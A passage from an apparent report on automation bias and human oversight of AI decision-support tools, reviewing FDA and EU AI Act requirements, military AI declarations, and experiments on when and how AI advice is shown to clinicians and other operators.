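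Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, by requiring people to check the output and not only to be able to. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses. Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, which could matter a great deal. Skitka's two-person crews showed that a second person does not automatically catch more errors.

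None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. The delay was partly meant to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies must comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Meanwhile, providers can consult national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

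### One tool under both tests

An outpatient clinic might use a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors when a patient has lost weight for no obvious reason. The tool uses the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and vital signs taken at the visit.

In the US, the tool passes the first two criteria because it uses ordinary medical information and no images or continuous sensor readings. It passes the third if it offers the doctor a list of possible diagnoses. If it gives only one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, it fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules in that case. To pass the fourth, it has to show the doctor which results it used, how its developers validated it and what is missing from the record, such as a thyroid test, all of which the clinic's doctors have time to read.

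If the maker adds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the alarm comes under FDA oversight, even if the list of diagnoses remains exempt. FDA lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support an urgent decision.

In the EU, the first step is to establish whether the tool is high-risk. ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus* lists medical devices among the products with the August 2028 deadline. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amended Act also contains a relief mechanism for particular sectors, so the maker should check which duties remain. If Article 14 applies in full, much of the material prepared for FDA will help doctors understand the tool's limits and interpret its output. The maker must also address automation bias and provide ways to override and stop the tool. Article 14 does not formally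 distinguish between offering one diagnosis and offering several, and it does not mention urgency. However, oversight must suit the context of use, and a nurse answering a sepsis alarm can do less checking than a doctor in a clinic.

The tool would probably still pass both tests if the clinic's doctors accepted every suggestion within two seconds, because the maker has given them what they need to review the advice. FDA could ask for usability evidence if it doubted that, and a European regulator could question whether oversight was effective, but neither text sets a minimum amount of thought.

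### Military AI

The United States developed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines, in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). Under Paragraph G, states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they understand a system well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about its use and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration, which Steene helped develop, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons.

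Kahn and colleagues found some support for relying on training. They gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. But the study included no untrained cadets, so the result may partly reflect who attends West Point, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

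The UN talks concern weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. They therefore exclude a system that recommends targets for an officer to approve, although that is where an operator might most obviously rubber-stamp advice. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful, and that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that an earlier draft had "detect, correct or mitigate". The new wording leaves out "detect", the verb that most clearly implied measuring the problem.

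The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Earlier that day, Türkiye said it understood that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In November, a review conference declined to open treaty negotiations. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

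### How much judgment the texts demand

The table compares the four provisions. Since they mostly do not specify what would prove compliance, the third column gives evidence that a regulator or buyer could reasonably request.

| | Legal force | Evidence of compliance | Is actual independent judgment required? | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US fourth criterion** | Binding condition for an exemption; FDA's guidance is not binding | Labels, screens, validation results, sometimes usability tests | No, only the means to review the advice | How to test whether doctors can review it |
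| **EU Article 14** | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Design records, instructions, training, a working override | No, except that two people must verify biometric matches | How aware of automation bias an overseer must be |
| **Military declaration, paragraph G** | Not binding | Training records and test results | No, only training that prepares people to judge | How much training is enough |
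| **UN draft of December 2025** | Not binding | Legal reviews, realistic simulations, training | Yes, about using the weapon, but not about each target | What "context-appropriate" means |

A buyer who wants evidence that operators use their judgment will have to ask for more than these texts require, such as data on how often operators catch the tool's errors in a realistic trial.

None of the four provisions addresses underreliance. Article 14 protects an overseer's power to override a system but does not mention the harm of overriding it wrongly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification for their own.

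## Choosing when the operator sees the advice

None of these legal texts specifies when the operator should see the tool's advice. The tool can show it as soon as the case opens, or hold it back until the operator has given an answer, asked for the advice, waited or done some work.

| Timing | What happens | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| **At once** | The case and the advice appear together | The operator loses no time and can weigh everything together |
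| **After an answer** | The operator records an answer, sees the advice and may revise | The operator has to look at the evidence, and a disagreement prompts a second look |
| **On request** | The advice stays hidden until the operator asks for it | People who chose to ask should pay more attention to the advice and resent it less |
| **After a delay** | The advice appears after a fixed wait | The operator forms a view while waiting and tests the advice against it |
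| **After work on the task** | The advice appears once the tool detects a set piece of work | The wait ends when the operator has done some thinking, however long that takes |

Every option except the first is a form of cognitive forcing, which uses friction at the moment of decision to make the operator do some analysis before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that fits.

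### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI tools. They recruited 199 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate one instead. An attentive person could often catch the mistake by looking at the photograph.

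Some participants had no AI. Others saw the advice at once with a short explanation, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three designs used forcing. In one, people answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the advice. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. Each participant tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions in each. The advice was wrong on three of the 12.

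| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Showing wrong advice at once cut the share of right answers from 49% to 8%, and forcing recovered less than half of that loss. Over all questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between forcing and plain explanations, and both groups did much worse than the AI alone. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance partly by making people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

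Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer one. It also lasted only about 15 minutes, and nothing important depended on the answers, so it can't show whether forcing still works on a professional who encounters it 50 times a day.

### Who dislikes forcing, and who gains from it

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were not significant. The main evidence that people dislike designs that help them is a correlation: the more people liked and trusted the system they had used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. That could equally be because more trusting people check the advice less, regardless of when they see it.

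Need for cognition, a stable personality trait, is how much a person likes effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split participants into a high and a low half. They concluded that forcing mostly helped the high half and worried that it would widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who do not.

Their figures support this only in part. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half, both significant gains. On the harder test of also choosing the best replacement, the high half rose significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the low half's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But a significant gain in one half and a non-significant gain in the other do not prove that the halves differ.

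Enjoying thinking did not protect people from overreliance either. With plain explanations, the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more followed wrong advice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half, largely because the other half made more mistakes of their own. Only the half who enjoyed thinking more trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. A hospital should therefore not assume that the staff who most enjoy thinking can do without forcing designs or will welcome them.

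### Experts who see the advice first

The best-known test of whether specialists resist wrong advice better than online volunteers is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

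| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The radiologists could also see the suggestion throughout, so the study didn't test whether answering first would have protected them from wrong suggestions.

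Newer studies show a consistent effect on beginners but a less clear one on veterans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as clear without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear with and without the false alarm.

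False reassurance may be worse than a false alarm, because it gives the radiologist no spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed the cancer, the median radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39%, and radiologists looked less often and for less time. This is weak automation bias, in which the operator never takes in the contrary evidence. It is the best reason to hold advice back until the operator has looked.

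### Experts who answer first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags at once, while the other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the flags and could then revise them.

Radiologists who answered first were less swayed by the AI, reporting 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags at once. Almost all of that gap came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, perhaps because radiologists look hard for the critical ones anyway. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but times varied so much between people that a small study could easily miss a difference.

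But the radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 findings, and revised only 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and answering first seems to have made the radiologists anchor on their own answers instead of the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people have trouble reversing decisions and feel more regret when they do, even when the reversal improves the result.

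That stubbornness had a price, because the AI was more accurate (94%) than either group (91% with flags at once, 90% after answering first). On the findings where the right answer was most certain, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small for so few people, but they show how a designer can work out whether forcing is worth it. If the tool is wrong in a share *w* of cases, forcing raises accuracy only when

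*w* × (gain when the tool is wrong) > (1 − *w*) × (loss when the tool is right)

With the veterinary figures, the tool would have to be wrong more than a third of the time for forcing to improve accuracy. With the meal figures, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the tool was wrong and lowered it by about five when the tool was right, so the tool would have to be wrong about one time in five. The simulated AI was wrong one time in four, close to that threshold, so forcing made little difference to overall accuracy. If a tool errs once in 50 cases, forcing on every case will almost certainly lower accuracy unless the operator's gains are much larger than in these studies. Forcing could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are far more harmful than the ones it causes.

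People do not always anchor so strongly on their own first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then made a final one. On average, they moved 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. An expert who gave a number can move halfway, but a radiologist who reported "no fracture" must either stand by it or admit a mistake. Tools that collect a first answer might therefore do better to ask for a probability than a yes or no, though neither study tested this.

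Operators can revise an answer without thinking it through again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone, then reassessed them with AI and gave a reason for any change. When they changed a rating, they cited trusting the AI more than themselves about as often as the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Some therefore became more confident in a diagnosis without seeing anything new in the image.

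### When the AI can read the doctor's answer

With a chatbot, the order is harder to choose because the operator's answer can also influence the chatbot's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 US physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, pasted the answer into the chat and then revised it.

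Physicians who saw the AI's advice before answering scored 85%, and those who answered on their own first and then saw it scored 82%. That difference was not significant, but physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians averaged on their first answers, given without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%.

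The AI had anchored on the physicians' answers. When it worked first, its list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 3% of the cases checked. When it had read the physician's answer, this rose to 48%, although it was instructed to disregard that answer. A doctor who receives such a second opinion may take it as independent confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own answer. To prevent this, the tool should complete and store its analysis before it receives the operator's answer.

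This trial also provides some evidence on two common worries about answering first. One is that operators who know advice is coming will enter a token answer. That does not seem to have happened here, since physicians using ordinary resources in an earlier study scored almost the same on the same cases, with a median of 74%. But the physicians in this trial were paid and observed, and those in a busy clinic may behave differently. The design of the form can also make token answers easier. In the veterinary study, every finding was set to "no" by default, so a radiologist in a hurry could have revealed the flags without entering anything.

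The other worry is that people will work around the requirement to answer first. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to do so departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer, whereas nobody in the other group did. Software can block that shortcut by refusing to run without an answer, but it can't make people think carefully about the answer they enter.

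Physicians did not object to either order. At least 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, although people who volunteer for a study of AI are probably keener on it than most.

### Advice on request

Showing advice only on request saves the operator time and avoids irritating them with unwanted advice. But it depends on operators knowing when they need help. A doctor who has overlooked a fracture has no reason to ask about it, so this timing does little to prevent errors of omission.

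Small obstacles can also discourage people from asking for advice when they should. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that revealed a language model's answer. For one group, on any subject where the person had beaten the model in a short quiz, clicking the button brought up both scores and a second button to confirm that they really wanted to see the answer.

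People in that group asked for the model's answer less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also asked less often in biology, where nobody saw the second button because nobody had beaten the model. The reminder seems to have lowered people's opinion of the model in general, even in biology, where it could help them most. A designer who adds an obstacle for one type of case should check whether people also ask for advice less often in other cases.

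### Waiting compared with working

Delaying the advice is the easiest option to build but the hardest to defend. For a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day, a 30-second wait on each adds up to 50 minutes, and the radiologist may not spend that time looking at the scans. The meal experiment also disguised the wait as processing time. A hospital that did this would be misleading its staff, who might stop believing the tool's other messages once they found out.

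Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested in *Who Thinks First?* whether the benefit comes from thinking or merely from waiting. They asked 398 people to write a short argument about the four-day working week from four source summaries. The participants then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages, half of them flawed, about the same sources.

One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third used a design called Engage-to-Unlock, whose chatbot only guided the writer at first. It offered to write text once a classifier found a position and at least one supporting argument in the draft. The fourth group started with the same guiding chatbot, but each person's chatbot offered to write text after the time someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group had taken to unlock that feature, whatever the draft contained.

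| | Ordinary chatbot | Matched delay | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the chatbot | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | 38% | 45% | 44% |

People using Engage-to-Unlock spent about five minutes less judging and five minutes more writing than people using the ordinary chatbot, so the total time was unchanged. They reported more effort but did not find the chatbot more disruptive. Their judgments of the passages were no more accurate overall, but when they spotted a flaw, they named its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the ordinary group. The guiding chatbot, which the ordinary group never had, may account for part of this difference.

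Comparing Engage-to-Unlock with the matched delay isolates the effect of engagement better, and the advantage is smaller in that comparison. Engage-to-Unlock users judged the passages about three minutes faster than the delay group and sent the chatbot more messages, but they were not significantly more accurate and copied about as much. Su and colleagues also recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a timer fault kept 14 of its 94 members from ever getting the unlock. Engagement probably adds something to waiting, but this study only supports the claim that people work faster, not that they judge better.

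It gives much clearer evidence that elapsed time is a poor measure of how much someone has thought. Of the 60 people who had not submitted when the delay ended, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written nothing. A fixed delay can also hold up someone who has already finished thinking.

Requiring people to work to unlock advice has its own weaknesses. The classifier checked whether people gave an argument but not whether it was good, so a stock opinion with a stock reason could have passed. Nine of the 107 people never unlocked the feature, which would be unacceptable if the hidden advice were a warning about a patient. Of the 98 who did, only 46 used it. Some may no longer have needed it, but a designer cannot assume that people will use advice once it is available.

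### Choosing a timing for each decision

Whether operators should answer before or after seeing the advice can depend on how much time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people write an essay giving a reasoned decision based on conflicting documents. With 30 minutes, those who started without a chatbot wrote better essays than those who had one from the start, but with ten minutes they wrote worse ones. Asking operators to answer first is therefore a poor choice when they lack the time to form a real answer.

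In the imaginary hospital, insulin advice for a stable outpatient should appear at once, because the tool makes better decisions there and staff have little to add. For biopsy decisions, the doctor should answer before seeing the advice. The doctor would enter the probability that the thyroid nodule is cancerous, with no default value, and name the feature that matters most. The tool would already have stored its own score. Because doctors seldom change their answers, the hospital could send cases where the doctor and the tool differ widely to a colleague who has seen neither answer.

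This arrangement also lets the hospital measure how often the doctor alone, the tool alone and the two together are right, which it did not know before. If the doctors do not improve on the tool, the hospital can switch to showing the advice from the start.

For the frail cancer patient choosing between surgery and comfort care, the tool could hide its survival estimate until the doctor records what the patient wants from treatment. As with any rule that requires a step before showing advice, a doctor could get past this one by typing something generic, so the hospital should occasionally compare the entries with what patients say they told the doctor.

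## Choosing what to show with the advice: reasons, doubts and counter-evidence

After the doctor enters a probability for the thyroid nodule, the tool shows its own answer. The designer must decide what else to show. The tool could also show its reasons, how uncertain its answer is, or evidence against its advice. Alternatively, it could leave out the recommendation and give the doctor only evidence or questions.

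| What the doctor sees | Example | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare advice** | "Suspicious. Biopsy." | The usual baseline in experiments |
| **Explanation** | The advice, with the nodule's irregular edge outlined | Many tests, mixed results |
| **Partial explanation** | The outline, with no comment on what it means | A few tests, in which people overrelied less |
| **Stated probability** | "Suspicious, 70%" | Some tests, mixed results |
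| **Evidence on both sides, no recommendation** | Irregular edge; no growth in two years | Little, and no gain in accuracy in a test with doctors |
| **Questions** | "Which finding would change your mind?" | Some laboratory tests; the medical design described below is a proposal |
| **Contrary evidence** | "Earlier scans show no growth" | Mostly a proposal |

### Why explanations can raise confidence but not accuracy

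Showing operators a bad reason often doesn't help them spot bad advice, though designers add explanations for that purpose. In the meal experiment by Buçinca's team, people who saw wrong advice with an explanation still followed it 64% of the time. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), drawing on earlier research, suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and so never examine the content. Language models make this worse because they can write equally fluent explanations for wrong and right answers.

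*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 master's students did visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either a short text by a language model or a heat map showing the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's answer.

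| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved students' accuracy but left their confidence about the same, while reading the explanation raised their confidence without much change in accuracy. When the AI was wrong, which is when students most needed the explanation to help, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after reading it. The experiment had only 27 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

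Unearned confidence can do harm later, because confident people are harder to correct. Students switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time when they had the lowest confidence in their first answer, and 36% of the time when they had the highest. If an explanation makes a doctor surer of a wrong diagnosis, the doctor may also be slower to accept a colleague's correction, although nobody tested that here.

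### People check when checking is cheap or pays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is avoidable because people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they gain from it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if the explanation is a long argument about a passage, people might as well read the passage, and those who want to read neither accept the advice.

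One experiment used mazes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall, so a person could catch the error by following it without solving the maze.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, it reduced overreliance and seemed to improve accuracy. These comparisons involved 340 people. Another 170 people were given the path in written directions ("left, up, right"). They overrelied more than those who saw it highlighted, and about as much as those who got no explanation.

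Overreliance also fell among 114 people solving large mazes when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them followed the AI's wrong answers.

The maze results support the cost-benefit account well, but mazes are unusually suited to explanations. Anyone can check a path to the exit by looking at whether it crosses a wall. An outline around a nodule's irregular edge shows where the tool found something, but it doesn't prove that the nodule is cancerous, so a doctor can read the explanation in a second and still be unable to check the advice. The blue path is even less realistic, because software that can detect an illegal step should withhold the answer rather than colour it in.

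Some medical advice is almost as easy to check as a marked path through a maze. Suppose a tool recommends stopping a drug because the patient's kidney function has fallen. If it links to the two blood results, a doctor can confirm the fall in seconds and notice if one result belongs to another patient. A paragraph on how kidneys process the drug would take longer to read and would not reveal the mix-up.

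Hospitals can't pay doctors 50 cents per scan, but they can hold them accountable for accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Skitka's team in which people made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a different part of the job, tracking a target, did not help. Reviewing doctors' accuracy gives them a reason to check the tool's advice, but if a hospital reviews only their overrides, they have a reason to agree with it.

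### The same support in two different tasks

Cohen and colleagues also compared several kinds of support. They gave visual puzzles to 100 students and logic problems from a US law-school entrance test to 80. Each group had 20 students, and each student answered ten questions. The experimenters chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

In the visual puzzles, students without AI got 24.6% right. Those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no type of added information improved accuracy significantly over showing the AI's answer alone. Students who saw AI-written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities, but the groups were so small that this difference was not significant either.

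In the logic problems, AI-written explanations made a large difference.

| Logic problems | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the students who saw AI-written explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%, and even they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the AI's answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more correct advice and only eight from correcting more errors, so explanations in this experiment mainly reduced underreliance.

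Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit logic problems, whereas solvers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The instructions to the AI may also have mattered. The experimenters asked it to explain its best answer to the puzzles, but to comment on each of the four options for the logic problems, which may have helped students compare them. The two studies also used different models, so we can't tell which of these differences was responsible. The logic study had no group without AI, and all the participants were science and engineering students.

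Showing probabilities did not help with the logic problems, likely because the model, ChatGPT-5, often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 nodules given a 70% chance of cancer turn out to be cancerous. Neither study calibrated its probabilities. A hospital can check the probabilities against its own biopsy results before deciding whether to display them.

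Software can also use a probability without relying on the operator to interpret it. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a rule they call selective automation would have performed on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's top answer if its probability was more than ten percentage points above that of the second choice, and otherwise kept the student's answer. With this rule, 69.5% of answers would have been right, compared with 60.5% when the same students saw the probabilities and decided for themselves.

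All of that improvement came from overruling students who had rejected correct advice. The share of correct advice accepted rose from 75.8% to 95.0%, which added about 11.5 points to accuracy. The share of errors corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%, which took away about 2.5 points. These figures were calculated from the answers of 20 people who had already seen the AI's prediction, not from a trial of the rule, so they give only a rough idea of what a hospital could gain by using confidence as a trigger.

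### Giving less, or giving both sides

A partial explanation withholds some of the tool's reasoning, so the operator has to work out the rest. A contrastive explanation gives the tool's reasons for choosing one option over a plausible alternative, such as a biopsy now rather than another scan in six months. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier studies found that such designs reduced overreliance, in some cases without lowering accuracy.

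Partial explanations are harder to justify in a hospital than in a laboratory. A doctor who misses a cancer because the tool withheld something relevant has good reason to complain. In the US, if the maker hides part of the basis for a recommendation, the tool could also fail the FDA's fourth criterion and lose its exemption from device rules. Contrastive explanations avoid both problems because they give the doctor more information.

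The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed going further and dropping the recommendation, which leaves the operator with nothing to approve without thinking. In what he calls evaluative AI, the operator names a possible answer, and the tool lists evidence for and against it. The operator can repeat this for other answers before choosing one.

When Cabitza and colleagues tested two-sided evidence with doctors, the doctors liked being prompted to reflect, but their accuracy did not improve. Two-sided evidence can also steer people. If the tool lists five signs of cancer and one of a harmless cyst, most doctors will read that as a recommendation. And if the tool is much more accurate than the doctor, withholding its answer wastes that accuracy. Evaluative AI therefore makes most sense where no single answer is correct, or where the doctor is at least as accurate as the tool.

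### Questions that argue against the decision

Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose adding a second system that asks the operator questions about the decision and gives no advice of its own. It receives the facts of the case, the first tool's recommendation and, optionally, information about the doctor's behaviour, such as which option the doctor prefers. It then looks for three things to ask about:

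- the weakest evidence for the decision the doctor is about to make;
- the strongest evidence for the alternative;
- missing evidence, such as a test nobody has done, that could have changed the recommendation.

They illustrate the idea with a 40-year-old man who has had back pain for over a year. A Dutch decision tool estimates from his questionnaires that he has a 28% chance of benefiting from surgery, so the surgeon sends him to a pain-management programme, where the pain persists. His pain spreads to both legs after he walks 500 metres and goes away from the legs with rest. He leans forward when he walks and finds walking downhill harder than uphill. A physiotherapist on the programme recognises these as signs of possible spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal around the spinal nerves. An MRI scan confirms it, and three months after surgery he has no symptoms.

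A reflection machine might have asked the surgeon at the first visit what could explain leg pain that comes on with walking, and whether an MRI would identify the cause. Such a question can help, as the physiotherapist's did in this case. But the case doesn't show that software would have picked that question, or how many other patients would have had a needless scan because of similar questions.

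The back-pain version was hypothetical when Haselager and colleagues wrote, although Cornelissen and colleagues had built a technical prototype of the general idea. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) have since classified the questions such a system could ask in clinical decisions. Their evidence consists of brief discussions with two medical and three educational researchers. Questions in general have some experimental support, as Danry and colleagues found that people judged better when an AI framed its explanation as a question.

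A machine that always argues against the decision can also lead people to reverse right decisions. Suppose that 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions are already right, and the machine questions all 100. Accuracy improves only if a question is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. Any trial of a reflection machine should therefore count how many right decisions are reversed because of the machine.

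### Defeaters

Veluwenkamp and Buijsman propose giving the operator contrary evidence directly. They borrow the term "defeater" from philosophy for information that removes or weakens the reason to believe the tool. An undercutting defeater shows that the tool may be unreliable in this case. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the tool's answer is wrong.

Suppose a tool diagnoses condition A from a scan. A warning that the patient moved during the scan would be an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to trust the diagnosis without suggesting a different one. In an example from Jovchevski and colleagues, the tool also shows laboratory results more typical of condition B. These results are a rebutting defeater, because they support a diagnosis incompatible with the tool's.

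Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias because they point to evidence that contradicts the tool. This is convincing for weak bias but less so for strong bias, since a radiologist who has noticed the nodule's spiky edges and deferred anyway will gain little from a message about them. A message that the tool has performed poorly on scans from this machine would weaken the radiologist's reason for deferring. But this may not be enough, since the imaginary loan officer knew the scorer had a similar weakness and still followed its advice.

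If the hospital's software can find evidence for condition B, it is sometimes better to improve the tool so that it uses this evidence in its diagnosis than to add a warning. Rebutting defeaters are most useful when the evidence is in a system that the tool does not read, such as laboratory results for a tool that reads only images.

Contrary evidence also has to be where the operator is looking. In the Vincennes disaster, the operators missed data showing that the airliner was climbing, not descending to attack. The data appeared only on screens far from the one that tracked the airliner's path.

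### Will operators just click through?

Jovchevski and colleagues support both reflection machines and defeaters but take several objections seriously. One is that operators will answer compulsory questions without thinking. They agree that this could happen, as it does with checklists and sign-offs. They recommend designing the machine to require answers specific to the case, ask follow-up questions the operator can't predict, and respond to the content of an answer, not just to whether there is one. They also admit that over months of use a language model and its user may adapt to each other until the questions become superficial.

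*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023), which proposes that people and machines reflect together on moral values, warns that people who are rarely asked to reflect may be distracted or unmotivated when the occasion arises.

Another objection is that too many defeaters overload the operator, who then has to do all the judging again or starts to ignore them. Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right number to research in each field. A designer can at least show only the one or two defeaters most likely to change the decision, and none when there is nothing specific to report.

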